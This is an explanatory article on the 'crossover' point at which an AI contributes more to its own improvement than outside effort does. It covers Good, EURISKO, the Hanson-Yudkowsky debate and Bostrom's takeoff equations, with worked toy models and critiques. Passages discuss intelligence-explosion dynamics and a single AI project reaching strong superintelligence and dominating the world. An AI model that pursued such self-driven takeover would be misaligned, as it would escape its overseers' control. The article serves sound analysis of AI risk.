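# The crossover point at which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do

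## Forerunners of the idea, 1965 to 2013

The crossover is the point past which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone and everything outside it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it this name in 2014. Suppose a research group makes 10 units of progress a year on an AI system, and the system starts to help. At first it adds 1 unit a year, so people supply 10 of the 11. Some years later it adds 5, and people supply 10 of 15. By the time it adds 12, it supplies more than half of the year's 22 units and has passed the crossover.

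The 10 units are outside effort, meaning everything that anyone or anything other than the system contributes to improving it. This includes its developers' work, the chips and electricity they buy, and the research others publish that they can use. In recursive self-improvement, an AI's improvements to itself make it better at producing further improvements. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in machine intelligence, driven by machines improving machines.

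Passing the crossover does not by itself mean that the group will reach an explosion. The 12 units might make the system a better researcher, so that it adds 20 the next year and 50 the year after. Or they might go into features unrelated to research, and the system could keep adding 12 a year indefinitely. Early writers on self-improving machines often did not distinguish between who does most of the improving and whether each improvement speeds up the next, and the earliest left out the years of shared work.

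### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the founding argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people need never invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes this passage on the opening page of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

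Good's argument depends almost entirely on its premise, a machine that outdoes every human designer. Such a machine has little need of human designers, so anyone who accepts the premise has already placed the machine at or near the crossover. It may only be near because Good compares the machine with one person at a time, and a machine better than any single engineer could still contribute less than ten thousand engineers working together. The argument leaves out the period in which a machine is a middling designer working alongside people, adding 1 unit or 5 to their 10.

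Good believed that people would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and much of his paper presents a theory of how assemblies of brain cells store memory and meaning. But he did not describe a gradual handover from human designers to machines.

### EURISKO

Within two decades of Good's paper, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had built a program that revised its own rules. His earlier system, AM, explored mathematics with heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". AM eventually stopped making discoveries, apparently because it could not find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes its successor, which he first conceived in 1976 and which treated heuristics as another field to explore.

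EURISKO stored heuristics as concepts, just as it did numbers and spaceships, so a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify heuristics. When Lenat applied automatic changes to heuristics written in ordinary program code, the results were almost always useless or worse. He had to devise a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots before small changes usually produced meaningful heuristics.

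The program's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game whose players design a space fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, though nobody connected with the program had ever played. Rule changes then nullified most of the fleet's odd features, but a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982. It is harder to say how much of this the program did itself. Lenat and his colleagues had added 146 concepts by hand to prepare it for the game, and George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, reported that it had discovered its design principles "with some help from its inventor". Lenat had also put the program's control code into a form that it could alter, but he wrote that these alterations "always resulted in bugs".

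Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made EURISKO a standard example in 2008, in blog posts that became part of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He granted that EURISKO was in one respect more recursive than humans, since it could change even the rules by which it changed its rules. But its improvements did not lead to enough new improvements, and it stalled. Lenat stepped in to prune the heuristics, but eventually he could not push it any further. Yudkowsky thought the program's ability to search for better designs was so far below that of the human intelligence that had produced it that it soon ran out of improvements it could find.

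If that is right, giving a program access to its own code does little to bring the crossover nearer. EURISKO could change its own code but did only a small part of the work of improving itself. However, the diagnosis rests on a single program and no measurements. The economist Robin Hanson objected at the time that Lenat had his own theory of why EURISKO slowed down. That theory was the basis for Lenat's next project, Cyc, which set out to give computers common-sense knowledge, largely by hand. Hanson found the theory plausible and thought Yudkowsky should respond to it. On either account, EURISKO lacked something that people would have had to supply.

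### Engelbart's tools and the outside world

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. The company keeps its best versions to itself, uses them to make better ones, and plans to stay hidden until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan could work.

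The nearest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and he then led a team that built many of them. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By Hanson's account the plan had everything UberTool would need, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because a good tool depends on thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. An isolated project loses most of that input, so he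 asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would fare any better.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He calculated that if a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work raises the total by half a percent, which is hard to distinguish from noise. He thought Engelbart had also misjudged which parts of the work took the most effort. Someone who overestimates tenfold the share of a writer's effort spent fighting the typewriter will expect a 20% gain from cut-and-paste and get 2%. This argument about shares comes close to stating the crossover condition: while outsiders do most of the improving, gains made inside the project barely raise the total.

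Yudkowsky disagreed that an AI would stay in that position. Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse, left their users' minds unchanged and could not design better tools themselves. But if an AI were asked to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories, and then replaced its own method with the new one, the designer itself would have improved. Yudkowsky held that nothing in human history had worked this way. Farming and science gave people more knowledge and more time to think, but natural selection had built their brains, and nobody could rewrite them. If an AI could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world had been doing, the 1% would grow.

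Hanson asked why "recursive" should apply only to changes in mental architecture. He argued that many past innovations had widened what people could deliberately improve, and that each addition had made the rest easier to improve, yet growth rates had very rarely changed. He also doubted Yudkowsky's offhand estimate that computers add 10% to a person's problem-solving, even when the problem is making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the important gain was the one that goes back into making still better tools, and that office work was no guide to it. Neither had data on that gain.

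A phrase of Yudkowsky's from December 2008 closely anticipates Bostrom's crossover. He wrote that natural selection builds the human mind, while an AI is built by "either human programmers or, after some point, the AI itself". He compared a new AI to a baby. Left to improve itself, it would stop making progress almost at once, so its programmers must improve it with their own knowledge, without any benefit from recursion, until it can make improvements large enough to lead to others. On this view, the AI's small early contributions hardly matter, and the crossover comes at about the same time as the intelligence explosion, roughly when the AI can do AI theory as human researchers do. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to explode, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He thought it possible, but less likely, that researchers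 could smoothly bring an AI up to average human ability while it was still poor at improving itself, and he said this would count against him to some degree.

He also proposed a way to test for feedback. Chip designers use computers, and some commenters took this to mean that progress in chips was already recursive. So imagine, Yudkowsky wrote, that Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old machines, or received machines from ten years in the future. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would move from eighteen months to nineteen or seventeen, which is weak feedback, though he admitted that he did not work at Intel and could be wrong. Then imagine that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. If computer speed grows as the exponential of the time researchers have spent thinking, *y*, and faster chips make them think faster, then

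d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

This goes to infinity at the finite time *C*. Yudkowsky meant the curve to show how much engineers who run on computers differ from engineers who use them. He did not offer it as a forecast, and he noted that physical limits would cut it off.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report frames the feedback question in terms of a number from nuclear physics, *k*. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago gradually drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each earlier step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last step, *k* was 1.0006, and the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the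 team shut the pile down.

Yudkowsky asked what the corresponding number would be for an AI that puts its cognitive gains back into further gains. He was careful to say that uranium proves nothing about minds. The picture serves to sort opinions:

- With *k* below one there is a "fizzle". A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, gives the simplest case, which he had used in 2008. If it can speed itself up by 20%, and the extra speed lets it find a little more to speed up, the total gain goes to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.
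- With *k* slightly above one there is a "combustion", like the steady growth of the world economy.
- With *k* well above one, and with gains that the AI can reinvest quickly, there is an explosion.

The system can pass the crossover before the reaction becomes self-sustaining. Suppose again that the research group contributes 10 units of progress a year, and that each unit, whatever its origin, enables the system to add *k* units the following year. Each year's 10 units then lead to 10*k* the next year, 10*k*² the year after, and so on. If *k* is below one, the yearly total settles at 10/(1 − *k*), and the system's share of it is exactly *k*. The system therefore reaches the crossover at *k* = ½, but the reaction becomes self-sustaining only at *k* = 1. A system that adds 12 units to the group's 10 has a *k* of about 0.55. Even at *k* = 0.9, when the system contributes nine-tenths of the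 progress, its contribution shrinks toward zero if the people stop.

The sum makes the strong assumption that *k* stays constant. If a system's *k* rose from one half to one within a few weeks, the gap between the two points would matter little, and Yudkowsky had expected something like this in 2008. If easy improvements run out as fast as the system gets better at finding them, the gap could last for decades. Economists later worked out a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that accounts for these diminishing returns.

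The order can also be reversed. If outside effort triples every year, a system with a *k* of 1.1 will settle at about 37% of the work, even though its own chain reaction would continue without help. Yudkowsky's report describes another case, a world with a great many AI projects that trade improvements freely. The vast majority of the pressure to improve any one AI comes from the rest of the AI economy or from published research. Improvements there lead to further improvements, but no single AI ever does most of the work of improving itself. The "combustion" view, which he attributes to Hanson while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it, is an example. Whether such a world has passed the crossover depends on whether "the system" means one AI or all of them.

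Yudkowsky leaned towards a single AI pulling ahead, mainly because he expected large returns on reinvestment. By 2013 he thought an explosion required far less than Good had specified, since natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to write a paper on computer science. His median guess for the starting point was somewhere between an improved compiler and many fast-running copies of a mind like the mathematician John von Neumann's. The latter could be superb at building AIs but poor at charming people, so it need not meet Good's definition.

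Yudkowsky did not rule out a harder case, in which no affordable amount of computing lets an AI build better AIs than people can until it can do computer science at a human level. Human researchers would have to keep improving it until then, because it could contribute little itself. Good had passed over this period. Yudkowsky did not name it or provide a way to measure how far through it a given system was. Bostrom's book, which Yudkowsky told his readers to expect, would name the end of the period and provide an equation.

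## Bostrom's definition and what it implies, 2014

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asks how long a machine would take to get from roughly human intelligence to something far beyond it. He treats this separately from how long people would take to build a human-level machine, so someone could expect building it to take a century and still expect it to go far beyond human intelligence within a week.

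To set out the problem he drew a graph of the most advanced machine's intellectual capability over time, with four landmarks on the curve:

- At the **human baseline**, the machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids available in a developed country. This starts what he called the takeoff.
- At the **crossover**, further improvement starts to be "mainly driven by the system's own actions" and no longer by what other people do to it.
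- At the **civilization baseline**, the machine matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity.
- With **strong superintelligence**, it vastly exceeds that combined capability, and the takeoff is complete.

A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Bostrom fixed the human and civilization baselines to the people of 2014, so in principle each has a definite height on the graph's vertical axis. The height of the crossover depends on how much outside help the machine is getting. A machine with one part-time programmer could pass it with little capability, but one with ten thousand engineers might have to be highly capable. Bostrom drew the crossover between the two baselines, but he called it a variable level and wrote only that a system may pass it at some time during the takeoff. He also doubted that it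 would be a sharp point, and suggested in an endnote that there might instead be an interval in which the system overtakes the outside research team on more and more of the tasks involved in improving it.

### Effort and resistance

Bostrom analysed the speed of the takeoff with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort spent on making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Bostrom said the equation is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Sebastian Benthall noted that the book gives no units for any of them, but he still found the model useful for making intuitions explicit.

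Recalcitrance can rise or fall as a system improves. People usually make the easiest improvements first, which leaves harder ones. But some improvements make others easier. Bostrom's example was a jigsaw puzzle, which is easy at the corners and edges, then gets harder, and gets easier again when few pieces are left.

He then divided optimization power by where it comes from:

*O* = *O*<sub>system</sub> + *O*<sub>project</sub> + *O*<sub>world</sub>

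The first term is the AI's own contribution. The second is the work of the programmers and engineers on the project, and the third is whatever the project can use from everyone else, such as better chips and published computer science. The last two together are outside effort. *O*<sub>project</sub> may exceed *O*<sub>world</sub> even when the world has far more talent, because most of that talent is busy with other things. The system reaches the crossover when

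*O*<sub>system</sub> > *O*<sub>project</sub> + *O*<sub>world</sub>

and Bostrom added that this should hold across all significant dimensions of improvement. Taken strictly, an AI that writes nearly all of a project's code but has no good ideas about what to build has not crossed over.

Past the crossover point, the system is in what Bostrom called a regime of strong recursive self-improvement. The word "strong" distinguishes this regime from the work an AI can do on itself long before then. In the first phase of his takeoff, which starts at the human baseline, the system may already put all its ability into improving itself, while people still supply most of the optimization power. Bostrom also counted designing a successor as self-improvement, so the AI need not edit its own code as EURISKO did.

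Bostrom specifies in his endnotes that *O*<sub>world</sub> includes only help that the project is still receiving. A completely isolated project has an *O*<sub>world</sub> of about zero, even though its computers, scientific concepts and staff's education came from the world economy and centuries of work. The crossover therefore compares only present contributions. Outside effort includes the work of a chip designer who is still making the AI's hardware faster, but not that of the people who wrote the billion pages it has already learned from.

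In the other endnote, Bostrom allowed that two AIs that are good at improving each other could be treated as one larger system. An economy of many AIs that trade improvements could then count as a single system too. But he gave no rule for how far to widen the system's boundary, and a wide enough boundary can make outside effort count as the system's own.

### The additive model

A small model makes the definition easier to work with. It is an illustration with invented numbers and forecasts nothing. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes differential equations as a logical choice for this kind of problem, because physicists, engineers and economists commonly use them to model feedback loops. Let *I* be the system's capability, and let

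d*I*/d*t* = (*E* + *sI*)/*R*

where *E* is outside effort, *sI* is the system's own contribution, and *R* is recalcitrance. The number *s* converts capability into effort, so a system that is clever but that nobody uses for research has an *s* near zero. Benthall put Bostrom's argument into the same form, with different letters.

The two kinds of effort are equal when *sI* = *E*, so the crossover is at *I* = *E*/*s*. Total effort there is 2*E*, so the pace is 2*E*/*R*, twice the *E*/*R* that outside effort would achieve alone. Bostrom noted the same doubling for his own example.

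Now set *E* = 10, *s* = 1 and *R* = 10 years, and start the system at *I* = 1. Ten units of effort then raise capability by one unit a year. The equation has the solution *I* = 11e^(*t*/10) − 10, which gives these values:

| Capability *I* | Years from start | Pace (units a year) | Growth rate per year | Pace compared with outside effort alone | System's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
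| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 110% | 1.1 times | 9% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 30% | 1.5 times | 33% |
| 10 (crossover) | 6.0 | 2 | 20% | 2 times | 50% |
| 100 | 23.0 | 11 | 11% | 11 times | 91% |

The pace of improvement rises smoothly, with no jump at the crossover, so someone who saw only the capability curve could not find the crossover on it. But as a percentage of what the system can already do, growth slows from 110% a year at the start to 20% at the crossover and 11% at *I* = 100.

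The fifth column is the AI-attributable speed-up, *m*, which is the present pace of progress divided by the pace there would be without AI help. It leads to a way of stating the crossover that needs no units for intelligence. If the present pace is *P*, the pace without AI help is *P*/*m*. Taking the AI away would therefore lose *P* − *P*/*m*, which as a fraction of the present pace is

1 − 1/*m*

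This is the counterfactual share. An AI that makes progress 10% faster has a share of about 9%, and one that makes it three times as fast has a share of two-thirds. The crossover comes at *m* = 2, where the share is one half. In the additive model, *m* is (*E* + *sI*)/*E*, so the share is *sI*/(*E* + *sI*), the last column of the table. Recalcitrance cancels out, so an observer can calculate the share without knowing how hard the next improvement will be.

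The two shares agree only because the model adds the contributions together. If people and machines each need the other to get anything done, removing either could stop nearly all progress, and the counterfactual shares would add up to more than one. The comparison also covers only how fast the present system would improve next month if it stopped helping, not how far the project would have got if no AI had ever helped.

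Bostrom held that the crossover "fundamentally changes the dynamic", because past it any increase in capability brings a proportional increase in optimization power. In the additive model this becomes true gradually, with feedback present from the start and at half its full strength at the crossover. Making the system 10% more capable raises total effort by 0.9% at the start, 5% at the crossover and 9.1% at *I* = 100. The percentage gain in effort is always the percentage gain in capability multiplied by the system's share of the effort. Yudkowsky's calculation about Engelbart follows the same rule, with a share of 1%.

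With more outside helpers, the system must reach a higher level before the crossover, but it gets there only slightly later. If *E* is 100 instead of 10, the system must reach *I* = 100 before it contributes as much as the helpers do. This takes 6.8 years, less than a year longer than before, because the additional helpers also speed up its improvement. The calculation assumes that the number of helpers stays constant. If outside effort grows, the crossover could come much later.

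### Three paths after the crossover

So far recalcitrance has stayed at 10 years. Suppose it stays there until the crossover and then either remains constant, falls as capability rises (*R* = 100/*I*), or rises in proportion to capability (*R* = *I*). All three give 10 years at *I* = 10, so the three systems are identical at the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after crossover | Years from *I* = 10 to *I* = 100 | The same without the system's help | Pace at *I* = 100 (units a year) | System's share at *I* = 100 |
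|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, *R* = 10 | 17 | 90 | 11 | 91% |
| Falling, *R* = 100/*I* | 6.0 | 23 | 110 | 91% |
| Rising, *R* = *I* | 73 | 495 | 1.1 | 91% |

With falling recalcitrance, capability goes to infinity 6.9 years after the crossover. With constant recalcitrance, it grows roughly exponentially, at a rate that approaches 10% a year. With rising recalcitrance, the pace drops from 2 units a year at the crossover towards 1, and at *I* = 100 the system is improving no faster than it was at the start, when it did 9% of the work. At that level it does 91% of the work in all three cases. Whether progress explodes therefore depends on recalcitrance, and the crossover only marks when the system starts to do most of the work.

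The crossover is also a poor guide to when self-sustaining acceleration begins, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Outside effort does not grow in these examples. With constant recalcitrance, progress was already speeding up in the first year, well before the crossover, while with rising recalcitrance it slows from the crossover onwards.

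Benthall reached the same result for rising recalcitrance. If it increases linearly with intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear and there is no explosion. He mistakenly wrote that Bostrom's book never mentions this possibility. Bostrom raised it immediately after his equation, noting that the easy improvements go first, and later argued that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided that optimization power grew quickly enough. The additive model partly supports this argument. If recalcitrance rises only with the square root of capability, the system takes about 34 years to go from *I* = 10 to *I* = 100, speeding up throughout.

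Bostrom worked through two of the three cases himself, in a box on the mathematics of an intelligence explosion. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and all the effort comes from an AI that devotes its whole intelligence to improving itself, so capability grows exponentially. The additive model approaches this exponential growth as outside effort becomes negligible.

His second case is the one that explodes. Before the AI can contribute much, a roughly constant outside effort, *c*, doubles the system's capability every 18 months. Steady effort that produces ever larger absolute gains means that each unit of gain is getting cheaper, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capability. Bostrom let that trend continue and added the AI's own effort:

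d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

Capability doubles in the first 7.5 months after the crossover. It has grown a thousandfold just before the eighteenth month, and at 18 months the curve goes to infinity. When recalcitrance falls in this way and outside effort is constant, the time from crossover to infinity always equals one doubling time at the unassisted pace, which is 18 months here. In the invented example above, that doubling time is 6.9 years.

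The extreme growth in this second case comes mostly from its assumption about the past. Bostrom based the 18 months on Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power per dollar, combined with advances in software. But he acknowledged in an endnote that investment in chip factories and the number of people in the industry had also risen, so Moore's law alone had not delivered such growth per unit of input. He thought an 18-month doubling more plausible once software was included. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance, and the curve would not reach infinity in a finite time. Bostrom offered both cases only as illustrations, and he expected physical limits to end the growth in the second if nothing else ended it sooner.

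Bostrom drew two conclusions from the box, and the table supports the first better than the second. The first is that feedback around the crossover tends strongly to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. This holds in every row, even the slowest, where the system's help saves more than four centuries. The second, bolder conclusion is that strong recursive self-improvement brings explosive growth "under a fairly wide range" of recalcitrance curves. That depends on how wide the range is and whether the real curve lies inside it, and the box contains no evidence on either.

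*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a similar pair of quantities. It models a whole AI research operation in which better AI makes research more productive, and some of that gain returns as a better successor. "Operational closure" is a property of the development process and is high when the operation evaluates and integrates AI-generated research efficiently. "Frontier hardness" measures how much less productive improvement becomes as capability advances, much like recalcitrance. Closure corresponds less closely to the crossover, because human researchers can be inside the system's boundary and still do a substantial part of the work when closure is high. The model also includes the delay before an improvement increases research ability, whereas Bostrom's equation and the additive model assume that every gain takes effect immediately.

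### Why Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff

Bostrom thought both halves of his equation would favour speed. Before the crossover, he expected optimization power to rise because people would try harder. Once a machine reached the human baseline, its promise would be obvious, so researchers would work longer hours and the project would recruit more of them and buy more computing power. If the result surprised the world, a small research project could become the focus of intense effort everywhere, though some of that effort would go to its competitors. He assumed that nobody would yet know of any remaining difficulty serious enough to scare investors away.

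After the crossover, the optimization power applied to the system would grow because the system itself was becoming more capable. Bostrom thought its capability might double in seconds in some scenarios, if the improvements came only from software or from using existing hardware and data. Improvements that required new computers or factories would take more time, though perhaps still not much by the standards of the world economy.

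He also saw several ways in which recalcitrance could be low near the human baseline:

- *Algorithms.* One missing insight might hold up a machine that is otherwise ready, so that it leaps past human level when somebody finds it. Or a general reasoning module might improve unnoticed for years while a set of specialised tricks still gives better answers, and then overtake them.
- *Content.* A machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at a computer's speed, could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks.
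- *Hardware.* A project whose software had proved itself could buy more machines. Bostrom thought this might easily multiply its computing power by several powers of ten, with another one or two from custom chips.

He called unused resources of the last two kinds an "overhang", meaning a stock of existing text or computers that a new system could absorb quickly. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014) summarised the chapter for an online reading group, and a commenter there asked why a machine that reads so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This has happened with language models, which developers train on a large part of the internet long before the models can do research. The same objection applies to hardware, since a project that could gain from more computers would probably have bought them earlier. An overhang also provides only a single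 gain, because recalcitrance rises again once the system has absorbed it.

Bostrom was less certain than his most vivid examples suggest. He wrote that the shape of the recalcitrance curve near human level was not well understood, and that improving the software of a human-level AI might or might not be hard. He added that the first such machine might come from a large project running on expensive supercomputers after Moore's law had expired, in which case the project could not cheaply multiply its hardware by a thousand. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely, but he could not exclude a slow one.

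Bostrom used the crossover in the book's next chapter, on whether one project could get so far ahead that it could dominate the world. He supposed that a project takes nine months to go from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and that its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader then reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover. He considered this a serious possibility because he saw an especially strong prospect of explosive growth just after the crossover. In the additive model, that prospect depends entirely on recalcitrance. If *R* is constant, going from *I* = 10 to *I* = 100 takes nearly three times as long as reaching the crossover, the reverse of the proportions in his example.

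The nine months are also a supposition, and the book has no estimate of how far above the human baseline the crossover lies. Grace set out the chapter's argument in ten steps and doubted that it held. The step she thought most controversial concerns the period between the human baseline and the crossover. It requires either that progress in that period is already fast enough to be explosive or that the crossover is close to human level. One machine as capable as one adult is a very small part of a research effort that employs thousands, so the second possibility needs its own argument.

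## Objections to the definition, 2014 to 2017

How close the crossover is to human level depends on how much an AI project needs from the rest of the world. Grace restated the crossover in *Superintelligence 6* as a point at which "the inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs", so that better outputs feed back into better inputs. She did this to avoid what she called ambiguities in Bostrom's wording. An input is anything the project uses to make its next improvement, such as working hours, tools, chips or ideas.

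Grace tried the idea on Google. She guessed that its staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5% of their working hours. If the company made its search engine 10% faster to use, they would save 0.05% of their time, about 14 seconds in an eight-hour day, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Many more such improvements would not add up to much either, because even a search engine that took no time to use could save the staff only 0.5% of their time, unless they started searching more.

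The feedback gets stronger if Google supplies more of what its staff use. Grace imagined that Google also drove their cars, coordinated their meals and organised their thoughts, and then made everything 10% better at once. The staff might become nearly 10% more productive, and she wrote that Google would then have reached the crossover. In the additive model, a company exactly at the crossover would gain only 5% from a 10% improvement, so the company in her example is well past it.

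Grace's version also compares different things from Bostrom's. His inequality compares the AI's contribution with that of everyone who works on it, including the project's own engineers. Grace compares the contribution of a whole project, staff included, with that of the outside world. In the Google example, people still do the thinking, so Bostrom would count most of the work as outside effort.

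Grace also plotted the growth of two imaginary projects that start at a tenth of the world's size with the same growth rate. One supplies all its own inputs, so it starts at the crossover. The other gets most of its improvement from the world until it has grown as large as the world, which is when it crosses over. The self-supplied project takes off far sooner and more abruptly. Bostrom's equation with falling recalcitrance gives curves of this kind. If the self-supplied project goes to infinity in 10 years, the other crosses over after about 19 years and goes to infinity after about 26.

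Grace's comparison shows that two projects improving at the same rate today can have very different futures, depending on how much of the improvement each one supplies. It does not show that help slows a project down. Grace set the starting paces equal, and under that equation an unhelped project can match a helped one only if each unit of its effort achieves eleven times as much. If their efforts were equally effective, the helped project would reach infinity about four times sooner.

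### The weak step in the argument

Grace's reconstruction of Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate takeoff has ten steps:

1. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. Optimization power will increase after that.
4. The ratio of the two will stay similarly high for a while before the crossover.
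5. Either a high ratio produces explosive growth before the crossover, or the crossover is close.
6. A human-level AI will therefore reach the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster, in line with the AI's own capacity.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. An AI at the crossover will therefore reach superintelligence within minutes to years.
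10. A human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

She gave page references to the book for steps 2, 3 and 7, but none for 4, 5 and 8. She thought step 5 was the most controversial, and she read the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky as mostly an argument about its two halves. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had attacked the same step on different grounds, arguing that faster thinking would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon limit it.

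The first half of step 5 holds only if extra effort produces much faster progress. Grace looked for evidence in renewable energy, which she chose before seeing the figures. Funding rose steeply in the early 1980s, which she attributed to President Carter's energy policies after the 1979 oil crisis. The measures of technical progress she found hardly changed in response, and some followed almost straight lines. A reader countered with genome sequencing, where he thought the Human Genome Project's funding had produced the expected fall in costs. Two conflicting examples are weak evidence, and neither technology was improving itself.

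She was more doubtful still about the second half. She agreed that a promising AI project would attract more people and money, but she thought this was "very far from saying" that the project would rival the world in producing useful inputs for itself. Effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time without those projects becoming their own main source of useful inputs. She wanted to know how much Bostrom expected effort to grow and where he thought the crossover lay, since at least one of these would have to be unusual for a single project to take over the world. She thought the chapter had not made the case, though she did not claim that he was wrong.

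### Hanson's review and a reply

Hanson made a similar point in his 2014 review of the book. He accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that this might greatly speed up economic growth. But he doubted that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could, within weeks, go from losing to a single person with ordinary tools to overpowering everyone. He argued that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to make better software, and that if better software makes further software easier to write, it does so for the project's competitors too. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then lose the revenue from selling them.

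Hanson based this on his view that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. In nine years as an AI researcher, ending around 1994, he had never seen a choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, then picturing a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. He allowed one exception, for software copies of human brains. A copy that almost works is of little use, so the first working one could move a lot of human ability into machines at once.

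AI developers later found general methods that improved many abilities together, which is evidence against having to build thousands of modules separately. But competitors can use the same methods, so this does not resolve his question about them.

The crossover is easier to reach under Bostrom's definition than either critic's comparison with the world suggests, because *O*<sub>world</sub> counts only effort that helps to improve the system. Suppose a million people work on computing, 2,000 of them work for the project, and everyone else's published research and better chips help it as much as 3,000 more staff would. The system reaches the crossover when it does the work of 5,000 people rather than a million.

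The reply has two limits. First, using shared knowledge does not deplete it, so one published training method can help every project in full. Outside effort can therefore be large even if few outsiders have ever thought about the system. Second, reaching the target means less as the target gets smaller. A system doing the work of 5,000 people is past the crossover, but the remaining 998,000 may be improving its rivals. Passing the crossover therefore does not answer Hanson's question about how one project gets ahead of everyone else.

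Expressing a system's work as a number of people also assumes that human and machine work can be measured in the same unit. In *What is optimization power, formally?*, a forum contributor checked every entry for the term in the book's index and found it defined only by Bostrom's equation, which depends on the equally vague recalcitrance. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed measuring optimization by how improbable a result would have been without it. The contributor objected that this might help someone recognise the product of an optimizing process but could not measure the pace of AI development. Someone replied that optimization power was a good informal concept as long as nobody took it too literally.

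Lenat had run into the same difficulty in 1983. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for EURISKO's winning Traveller fleet and the program about 40%, but added that neither could have won alone, which would give each a counterfactual share of 100%.

### What counts as the system

The answer also depends on whose work counts as the system's own. Suppose a laboratory's next model takes 100 units of useful effort this year. The laboratory's current model supplies 15 of them, its older and smaller models 10, its staff 35, AI systems elsewhere 15, and people elsewhere 25. The table keeps these contributions fixed and changes only which of them count as the system's own.

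| What counts as the system | Units it supplies | Share | Past the crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current model | 15 | 15% | No |
| The laboratory's whole line of models | 25 | 25% | No |
| The laboratory, with its staff and models | 60 | 60% | Yes |
| All AI, wherever it runs | 40 | 40% | No |

Counting a single model's contributions is awkward, because developers soon replace the model and the count starts again with its successor. Bostrom's remark that designing a successor counts as self-improvement fits the whole line of models better.

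The laboratory is the closest match to Grace's "project" and the only row past the crossover. But it would be past the crossover even without AI, because its staff would still supply 35 of the remaining 60 units, or 58%. Drawing the boundary around the laboratory is useful for Hanson's question of whether one organisation can do without the others, but it doesn't show whether machines have taken over the work.

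Counting all AI together separates machines from people most clearly, but it hides differences between laboratories. If the AIs of ten equal laboratories did all the research and shared it, much as projects trade improvements in the world Yudkowsky describes, AI as a whole would be far past the crossover. Each laboratory's own models, however, would contribute only a tenth of their improvement.

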